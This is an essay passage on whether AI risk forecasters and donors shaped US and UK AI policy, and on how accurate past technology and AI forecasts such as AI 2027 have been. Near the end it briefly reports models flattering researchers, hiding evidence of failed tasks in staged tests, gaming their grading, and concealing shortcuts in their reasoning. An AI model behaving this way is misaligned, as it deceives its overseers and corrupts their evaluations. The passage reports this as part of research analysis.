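President Biden seems to have had other concerns in mind. Bruce Reed, then deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien (2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*) that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had learned that three seconds of a voice were enough to fake a conversation. Biden also believed that the government had acted too late on social media. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said that it gave him "plenty more to worry about", much as *WarGames* had worried Reagan forty years earlier.

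These worries led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content, which the order covers but none of Alstott's six recommendations mention. Former president Obama also worked on the order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

RAND therefore reached the officials who wrote the order, and the order contains measures like the ones it proposed. But it is doubtful that RAND changed those officials' beliefs, because Matheny and Alstott had worked in the same White House offices until 2022 and some of the officials were their former colleagues. ChatGPT and the companies' voluntary promises had also brought the subject to Biden's attention without RAND's help. RAND's most likely effect was to make the order more specific about very large models and biological weapons.

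Successive drafts would settle this if they carry dates and names. Cruz's case would be disproved if a White House draft contained a reporting duty and the 10²⁶ figure before RAND first contributed. A RAND memo that predates any White House draft would confirm much of his case. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and list its meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). The White House's files open to public requests in January 2030, five years after Biden left office, but the law allows a former president to keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years.

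The evidence that RAND influenced an individual leader is clearer in Congress. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses, Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later, Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of AI's most extreme risks, but Congress did not enact it. The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already afraid before the hearing, so the witnesses probably strengthened his belief and added some detail to it.

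### The money and the people

Cruz and other critics thought that RAND's advice reflected the views of its donors. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it, and Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Cruz wrongly called the foundation "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; its money came from the couple, not from the companies.

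Matheny connects most of the organisations in the dispute. He directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, led technology and security policy in Biden's White House, and became president of RAND in July 2022 (U.S. Congress, *Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023). The foundation also funded CSET, giving $55 million to launch it in 2019 and two more grants in 2021 that brought the total above $100 million.

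RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, $10 million in May for biosecurity, and another $10.5 million in October, the month of Biden's order. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny could spend the October gift as he saw fit, and he divided it among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre on China and a research fund. Later gifts included $6 million from Open Philanthropy for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The gifts since April 2023 total about $40 million.

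The foundation also paid for people inside government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. By October 2023, each of the three senators who led work on AI for the Senate majority leader had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law and whose fellow came straight from OpenAI. Horizon said that it did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity".

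The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records released that April. It reports that Matheny, while working at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profit organisations. Buchanan helped to design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to keep such controls. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, whereas the donor's money paid the salaries of the Horizon fellows. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

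#### Did the donors buy opinions?

Critics suspect officials heard a donor's opinion presented as neutral expertise. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing requirements would favour the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

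One reply is that donors look for people who already agree with them, and the dates support this in Matheny's case. He published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007, twelve years before Open Philanthropy funded CSET. The foundation's explanation of that first grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and warns that the foundation would have to reconsider its support if he left. Its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) again cites his record in explaining a later $2.5 million grant to RAND. Alstott's licensing plan was circulating in the same month as the first 2023 gift to RAND, so he had probably worked out the main ideas before the money arrived.

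The claim that the foundation was working for the AI companies is weaker still. One risk the foundation listed for the CSET grant in 2019 was that drawing attention to AI and security might lead governments to regulate too soon. The companies also disagreed about licences. Altman urged Congress to adopt them, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners". Matheny did sit on the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but its members have no financial stake in the company. VentureBeat reported that his term would end on 31 December 2023, although Cruz's letter still listed him as a member the following September.

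But donors can bias the advice a government gets without changing any specialist's mind. If a foundation pays for most of the specialists who worry about catastrophe to work in Washington, and few other specialists work there, a senator who asks around will overestimate how common that worry is among specialists.

Both Horizon and its critics attributed the influence partly to Congress's shortage of technical staff. Other donors had noticed the same shortage. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, indirectly paid the salaries of people in the White House science office. That office already had outside money before the effective altruists arrived, so their influence should be compared with that of other donors and company lobbyists. The best evidence of more than ordinary donor influence would be letters between the foundation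 and RAND about drafts, particularly if a recommendation changed after a donor objected to it.

### Britain before Bletchley

The British government changed its position within about ten weeks. At the end of March 2023 it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and treated existential risk as a remote possibility to keep under review. On 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would hold the first global summit on AI safety.

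The people known to have spoken to Sunak in between were mostly company executives. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official statement listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a Californian research charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three executives signed it. Sunak responded the next day that the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

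His advisers came from similar circles. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak chose in June to lead a new AI taskforce, was a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow their race to what he called "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit as the prime minister's representative, had built a business that funds start-ups. The taskforce's advisory board, announced in September, included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had left OpenAI to found a group that studies how to keep AI under human control. In October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* claimed in passing that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. That may fit some of the taskforce's researchers, but it doesn't describe Hogarth or Clifford well, and it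 leaves out the executives.

Sunak gave his own view in a speech on 26 October. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, but added that some experts thought this would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. The quotation shows that he had encountered the idea through the Center's statement. GO-Science published its first AI scenarios the same week. They gave delegates something to discuss, but Sunak had announced the summit in June, so they cannot have persuaded him to hold it.

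On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent institute for testing AI models. It is hard to say what would have happened without the warnings. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and on 1 May Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers. Boak and O'Brien noted on the eve of the summit that Sunak also had a political reason to be interested, since he hoped to make Britain a centre for AI safety.

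Foresight institutions probably influenced Sunak mostly indirectly, through the heads of AI companies. The circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky had introduced the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI to the argument that AI could cause human extinction years earlier, and a prime minister is more likely to listen to the people building a technology than to a philosopher. The briefing papers for the meeting of 24 May would show whether officials had already raised extreme risks or the company heads raised them first. British government records normally reach the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may not see these papers until the 2040s.

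### What JD Vance took from "AI 2027"

Vance has said publicly that he read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, a month after the forecast came out, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* interviewed him for a podcast on which Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had just appeared. "I worry about this stuff," Vance said. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might keep going, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. *AI 2027* centers on the same dilemma. It has two endings, and in the one where the Americans refuse to slow down for fear of China, AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario was meant to warn readers about the race itself, but Vance came away talking about the danger of losing it.

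He probably thought so before he opened it. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By May he was willing to say publicly that he was worried, a change in tone and perhaps in belief. But he also suggested that moral leadership on AI should come from the Pope more than from the American government, so he was probably not about to propose a law.

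No one can trace a later decision to *AI 2027*. The Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove regulation, and the next month Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. The plan also included testing advanced models for national security risks and requiring that DNA orders from federally funded institutions be screened. Both ideas are older than the scenario, and federal guidance on DNA screening dates from 2010. A record showing that Vance's office requested a briefing on loss of control between April and July 2025 would be good evidence that reading the scenario had made a difference.

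In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its scenario with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which tries to show how America could slow down without handing the lead to China, a question Vance couldn't answer. In the plan, the two governments make a deal in 2029. They open all AI research to inspection, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up, and each side keeps the means to destroy the other's AI computers if the deal breaks down. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after years in which nobody has been racing in secret. The group compares this plan with four other ways the United States might respond.

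The plan in *AI 2040* is so specific that its influence would be easy to recognise. A proposal to make every laboratory's research public would be much stronger evidence of that influence than an American proposal for talks with China, which would prove little because many people have called for such talks.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he met President Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on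 the need for some "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he gave no details and that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control".

Trump could have said all of this without changing his mind. He used "hoax" to describe the idea of AI destroying humanity, and someone who finds that idea absurd can still want guardrails against hackers or weapons that fire on their own. He has not publicly withdrawn the remark. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

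Policy towards China had also begun to change before his language did. In September, after an earlier summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The November meeting continued that effort, which had started in the same month as the "hoax" remark.

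The case that forecasters changed what governments believed is weak on timing and content. In July, *AI 2040* called for a deal with China, early enough to have influenced the two presidents, but they announced neither inspections nor open research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America noted in November that no written statement mentioned this. The idea closely resembles Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which sharply shortened its forecasts, came out on 10 November, too late to explain the task force and probably too late to explain the remark about guardrails.

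Bostrom's book made "superintelligence" a familiar word among technology executives, and Trump has now put it in the name of his government's task force. But AI companies had been using the word in their publicity for at least a year, so he could easily have picked it up from them. His use of it is weak evidence of a changed belief, just as the West German politicians' talk of "quality of life" was.

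Progress in AI is a more likely reason for Trump's task force, although the most famous results came slightly too late. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, on 6 October, two days after Trump announced the task force (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Officials may already have known about unreleased models. If so, the intelligence agencies' involvement would make sense, and the president may have been reacting to what the systems could do rather than to predictions.

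Incidents can explain part of the sequence. The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking an AI tool. The theft came after the task force but before the remark about guardrails.

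The midterm campaign could also have prompted the task force, which Trump announced a month before the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. A president worried about the vote had reason to sound less dismissive. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races, but Trump could not have known that in October, and politicians respond to what they fear voters care about.

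People who advise the president also disagree. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to business, notes that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, used to be chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm. Thiel's turn against Yudkowsky shows that an adviser's access to the forecasters' ideas doesn't tell us what that adviser would have recommended.

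The election campaign and the talks with China are the rival causes that best fit the dates, with AI progress close behind. No public record shows that Trump read or heard a particular forecast, that it changed his view of the danger, or that he set up the task force because of it. His briefings from between 14 September and 4 October would be the most useful documents. If they contain test results from unreleased models, AI progress was probably the cause. Polling memos would point to the election, and a date or probability copied from a published forecast would be evidence that the forecasters influenced him.

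## Were the forecasts accurate?

A wrong forecast could have worsened an official's judgment even if it reached the right person. Less than half of twentieth-century technology forecasts came true on time, and forecasters usually expected too much. People who forecast AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly expected too little. These results help little in judging forecasts of catastrophe, which are far harder to score.

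### RAND's forecasts of 1964

For RAND's 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of them worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants. The six Europeans included Bertrand de Jouvenel, whom the Ford Foundation was then funding. There was one panel each on science, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people returned each one. For most events, each expert gave the year by which the event had an even chance of happening, and the panel's forecast was the median of those years.

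| Event | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | 1969 |
| Computers look up legal information | Mid- to late 1970s | Commercial services began in 1973 |
| Automation of offices and services displaces a quarter of the workforce | Mid- to late 1970s | Has not happened |
| Machines translate with correct grammar | Mid- to late 1970s | Late 2010s |
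| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | No power station runs on it |
| A machine scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | No machine could take such a test in ordinary English until the 2020s |
| Commercial passenger flights by ballistic rocket | 2000 | Has not happened |

The Moon landing is the most impressive correct forecast, but President Kennedy had set a deadline for it in 1961 and NASA was spending heavily to meet it. Gordon and Helmer themselves attributed the space panel's close agreement about the near future to a firm timetable. The same panel's forecasts of a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000 failed after governments cut their space budgets.

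The automation panel predicted well what computers would do with records, but not when they would handle language. It also underestimated its own uncertainty. Across the study, the date by which experts were 90 per cent sure an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave it even odds. On that pattern, a panel that gave even odds of a high-IQ machine by 1990 would have been 90 per cent sure of one by about 2011.

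Its forecasts about jobs matter most for technology risk. Almost all the respondents considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. Of ten remedies, they rated creating new kinds of work highest and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation lowest. Gordon and Helmer went further and warned that most people's way of life might become "economically useless". Over the next twenty years, the number of employed Americans rose from about 69 million to about 105 million. Leaders who had prepared for mass unemployment by 1984 would have focused on the wrong problem, although retraining programmes might have been useful anyway.

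The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 per cent. For a war within 25 years, Gordon and Helmer give 25 per cent in their summary and 20 per cent in the text. No such war had broken out by 1989, but this does not show that the estimates were accurate, because it is also consistent with an estimate of 2 per cent. The estimates also depended heavily on recent news. Among the experts who answered in both June 1963 and January 1964, nobody raised the ten-year figure, and the median reduction was a fifth. In those seven months the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, which is a weak reason to lower a ten-year forecast by that much.

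The panel's view of how a war would start is more informative. It attributed 82 per cent of the risk to the escalation of a crisis or a small war, 11 per cent to accident, and only 7 per cent to a surprise attack in a time of calm. Wohlstetter's bomber studies for RAND had concentrated on surprise attack. The panel may have thought that danger had shrunk because the Air Force had followed his advice, but an official who knew only his studies would have had a different view of the main danger than one who had read the panel's answers.

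The experts underestimated population growth. They forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and thought the total might reach 8 billion by 2100, but it reached that number in 2022. *The Limits to Growth* later overestimated the 2000 population by almost as much as the experts had underestimated it.

In RAND's favorable retrospective on the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) writes that many of the predictions came true, citing automated translators and oral contraception. The contraception forecast was easy, because American pharmacies had sold the pill since 1960. The translators arrived some forty years late, so an official who had planned around having them in the 1970s would not have considered that forecast a success.

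### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000* in 1967, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 the technology analyst Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 forecasts met that standard.

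The judges gave their best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, television broadcast directly from satellites, and lasers. They gave their worst marks to those of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright reported that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were good and timely. He attributed this to steady trends. Engineers kept making chips smaller and cheaper for decades, and a forecaster in 1967 could extend that trend, whereas hibernation had no comparable trend to extend.

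A score of 45 per cent would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had thought each item about as likely as not, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have put each of the first 100 above 83 per cent, which makes them extremely overconfident. By comparison, ordinary people who say they are 90 per cent sure of a hard general-knowledge answer are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

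Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations had a date in its title, so it is hard to accept their disclaimer that they were not trying to predict particular aspects of the future. A better defence is that nobody polled other experts on the same 100 items in 1967, so we can't tell whether a leader would have done better by asking someone else.

Larger samples give similar results. The historian George Wise studied more than 1,500 public predictions made by Americans between 1890 and 1940, and found in 1976 that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than other people. Predictions about the social effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. In 2012, Carie Mullins reviewed several hundred later forecasts and found that those looking more than ten years ahead were the least accurate, and that forecasts based on measured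 trends were more accurate than those based on judgment.

### Why Ray Kurzweil scores both 86 and 7 per cent

Kurzweil's books helped persuade the technology executives Bill Joy and Shane Legg that intelligent machines were coming. Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the list Diamandis had cited and put its accuracy at 7 per cent.

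Counting the 12 late predictions as wrong lowers the score only to 78 per cent, so leniency about dates explains little of this gap. Most of it must come from different judgements about whether a prediction came true. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that people's remaining time would stop shrinking.

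| Grading rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The stated thing must happen by the stated date | Wrong, because gains stayed far below a year per year |
| It may happen a year or two late | Wrong, and by 2016 Kurzweil expected it by 2029 |
| The trend must continue in the stated direction | Right, because Americans lived longer on average in 2011 than in 2001 |

The third rule gives credit for something nobody doubted. The first gives no credit for partial insight, but it is the one a leader needs, because a health ministry would plan very differently for slowly lengthening lives than for lives with no expected end. Luu also traces the mistake to Kurzweil's claim that people were gaining almost half a year of life every year, when the American figure was about 0.2 years, and to his assumption that the gains would accelerate.

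Other well-known futurists also scored badly under Luu's rules, with 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for Patrick Dixon. Luu concludes that poor forecasters apply one big idea to everything and never study their own mistakes, while good ones know a subject deeply. The claim about good forecasters is weaker, because Luu chose them from memory, knowing that they had been right, and Wise's much larger sample showed almost no advantage for specialists. Kurzweil's low score over many topics also doesn't settle whether he was right about human-level AI arriving in 2029, the forecast that mattered most to Joy and Legg. That date looked eccentric for years but no longer does.

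Grading rules can change a forecaster's score even when every result is published. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit. One partial hit was a forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 American elections. It did become a campaign issue, but a candidate deciding how much to spend on it needed to know whether it would affect the elections.

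### The record of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Vice President Vance read it within weeks. Unlike most scenarios, it had the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". In the story, clumsy AI assistants appear in 2025, and AI coding systems start to change software work. The leading company then uses its models to speed up its own research. In 2027 AI takes over all of the company's programming, and by the end of that year the company has superintelligence.

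Early in 2026 the group graded the part of the story set in 2025.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

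Measurable progress overall ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario ended in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of the speed, it would take about 49 months, which moves superintelligence to the middle of 2029. The group also expected growth in computing power to slow. With that adjustment, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence would begin in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030.

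The group graded its own work, but it chose a method that lowered the score, which makes the grading more believable. It averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent. The group also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete had grown at two thirds of the pace predicted by the incorrect curve, but was slightly ahead of a corrected one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace.

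#### The postponement

The dispute over the scenario's date began before this grading. Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described this remark as backpedalling. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that programming would be fully automated three to five years later than its earlier model had predicted.

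In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He had said from the start that the scenario's exact course of events was very unlikely, and he thought such stories helped AI companies raise money. He also described the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as furious at having been sold "a bill of goods".

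Marcus was right that a leader who took 2027 as the expected date had been misled. The group had given later dates in April 2025, but in less visible places. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, said that Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 during the writing and that other members had medians up to the early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as what would happen if progress were faster than in about 80 per cent of possible futures. It also admitted that the team had kept the year partly because changing it would have been annoying, which was a poor reason for a document that reached a vice president.

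It is less clear that anyone in the White House had relied on the date. Krishnan had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction in August 2025, months before Kokotajlo's remark, so he is very unlikely to have planned around it. The postponement gave him an argument for that view.

#### The dates move back

Kokotajlo's forecast timelines then shortened again with each update. The milestones in the table differ, but they are close together in the group's model. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one that it would choose to keep over the world's best human research staff.

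| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. They lowered their estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to about four.

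METR's report on Anthropic caused the change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI was already speeding Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and called for an immediate pause.

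In the update, the forecasters also admitted an error. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November. A 4 per cent forecast for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.96², or 0.92, where the worst possible score is 1. The method had failed badly on the quantity that matters most to it, and nobody yet knows whether the revised version is better.

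Others thought the group had overreacted. Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings but wrote in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were changing their dates too quickly. METR had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master every other field. Many people who expect a long wait for superintelligence think that step will be slow because it needs data from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and complained that people were only then reacting to what the companies had been saying for months.

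*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Much of the movement that Mowshowitz describes was a response to the METR report, so if METR's estimate is wrong, those forecasts are wrong too. A minister who saw several groups shorten their forecasts in the same month might wrongly conclude that experts had reached the same answer independently.

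Three large revisions in a year also make the forecasts hard to use. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive by October 2070. A government that planned around the median would have relaxed its preparations in December 2025 and rushed to speed them up eleven months later, while one that planned for the whole range would have had little to change.

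### Who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He found that superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Reading a leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have given good forecasts.

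| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI reliably completes three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

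Todd had given the last of these a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw it, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his misses to two assumptions. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that test scores rise in a straight line. When a model goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard test, it has doubled its score, and a comparable step from 10 per cent would take it to 20, not 12.

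Company leaders had strong reasons to promise rapid progress, yet their forecasts were nearly right, which is some evidence against the view that forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome deserve little trust. The leaders also had the best information, since they could see models that the public could not. But progress was unusually fast over those 18 months, so anybody who always predicts fast progress would have done well, and the leaders' forecasts would have looked much worse if the trend had slowed. Todd's comparison is better evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress than that executives have good judgment.

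The errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and expecting it to advance quickly. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill, and too high on the test of software faults for which *AI 2027* also overestimated scores. They expected three leading companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. As in Wise's sample, they were better at forecasting the technology than its effects on the world.

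### Pace and harm

Most of the scores above are for forecasts of how quickly AI will improve. Those forecasts can be accurate even if the forecaster is wrong about how AI will affect people. The few forecasts of harm that anyone can check have a mixed record.

Forecasters in the same survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers in 2025. The median forecast was 60 per cent for hacking, 65 per cent for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. But even though three quarters of these forecasters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that advanced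 AI would have extremely bad results, they underestimated how soon a model could help a person with basic training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

The question measured a company's opinion of a danger rather than any actual weapon or victim. A company can also stop tracking a risk altogether. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so nobody could score the fourth forecast.

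*AI 2027* made more specific predictions about how models would misbehave. By late 2025, its fictional model often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it failed a task so that it will get better ratings. Real models do both. Researchers have caught models gaming their grading during training, and have found that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts instead of to stop taking them.

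These findings support the scenario's description of the problem, which sceptics can no longer dismiss as science fiction. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because researchers had already documented flattery by language models by 2023. The same passage was also too optimistic about harm. It said that AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, called itself "MechaHitler". The group lists this as only a possible counterexample because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

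The sceptics have been right about jobs so far. Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there has been none. The RAND panel's mistake about the 1970s is a reason to be cautious about claims of imminent mass unemployment, but it is weak evidence about machines that can do far more than any computer of that decade.

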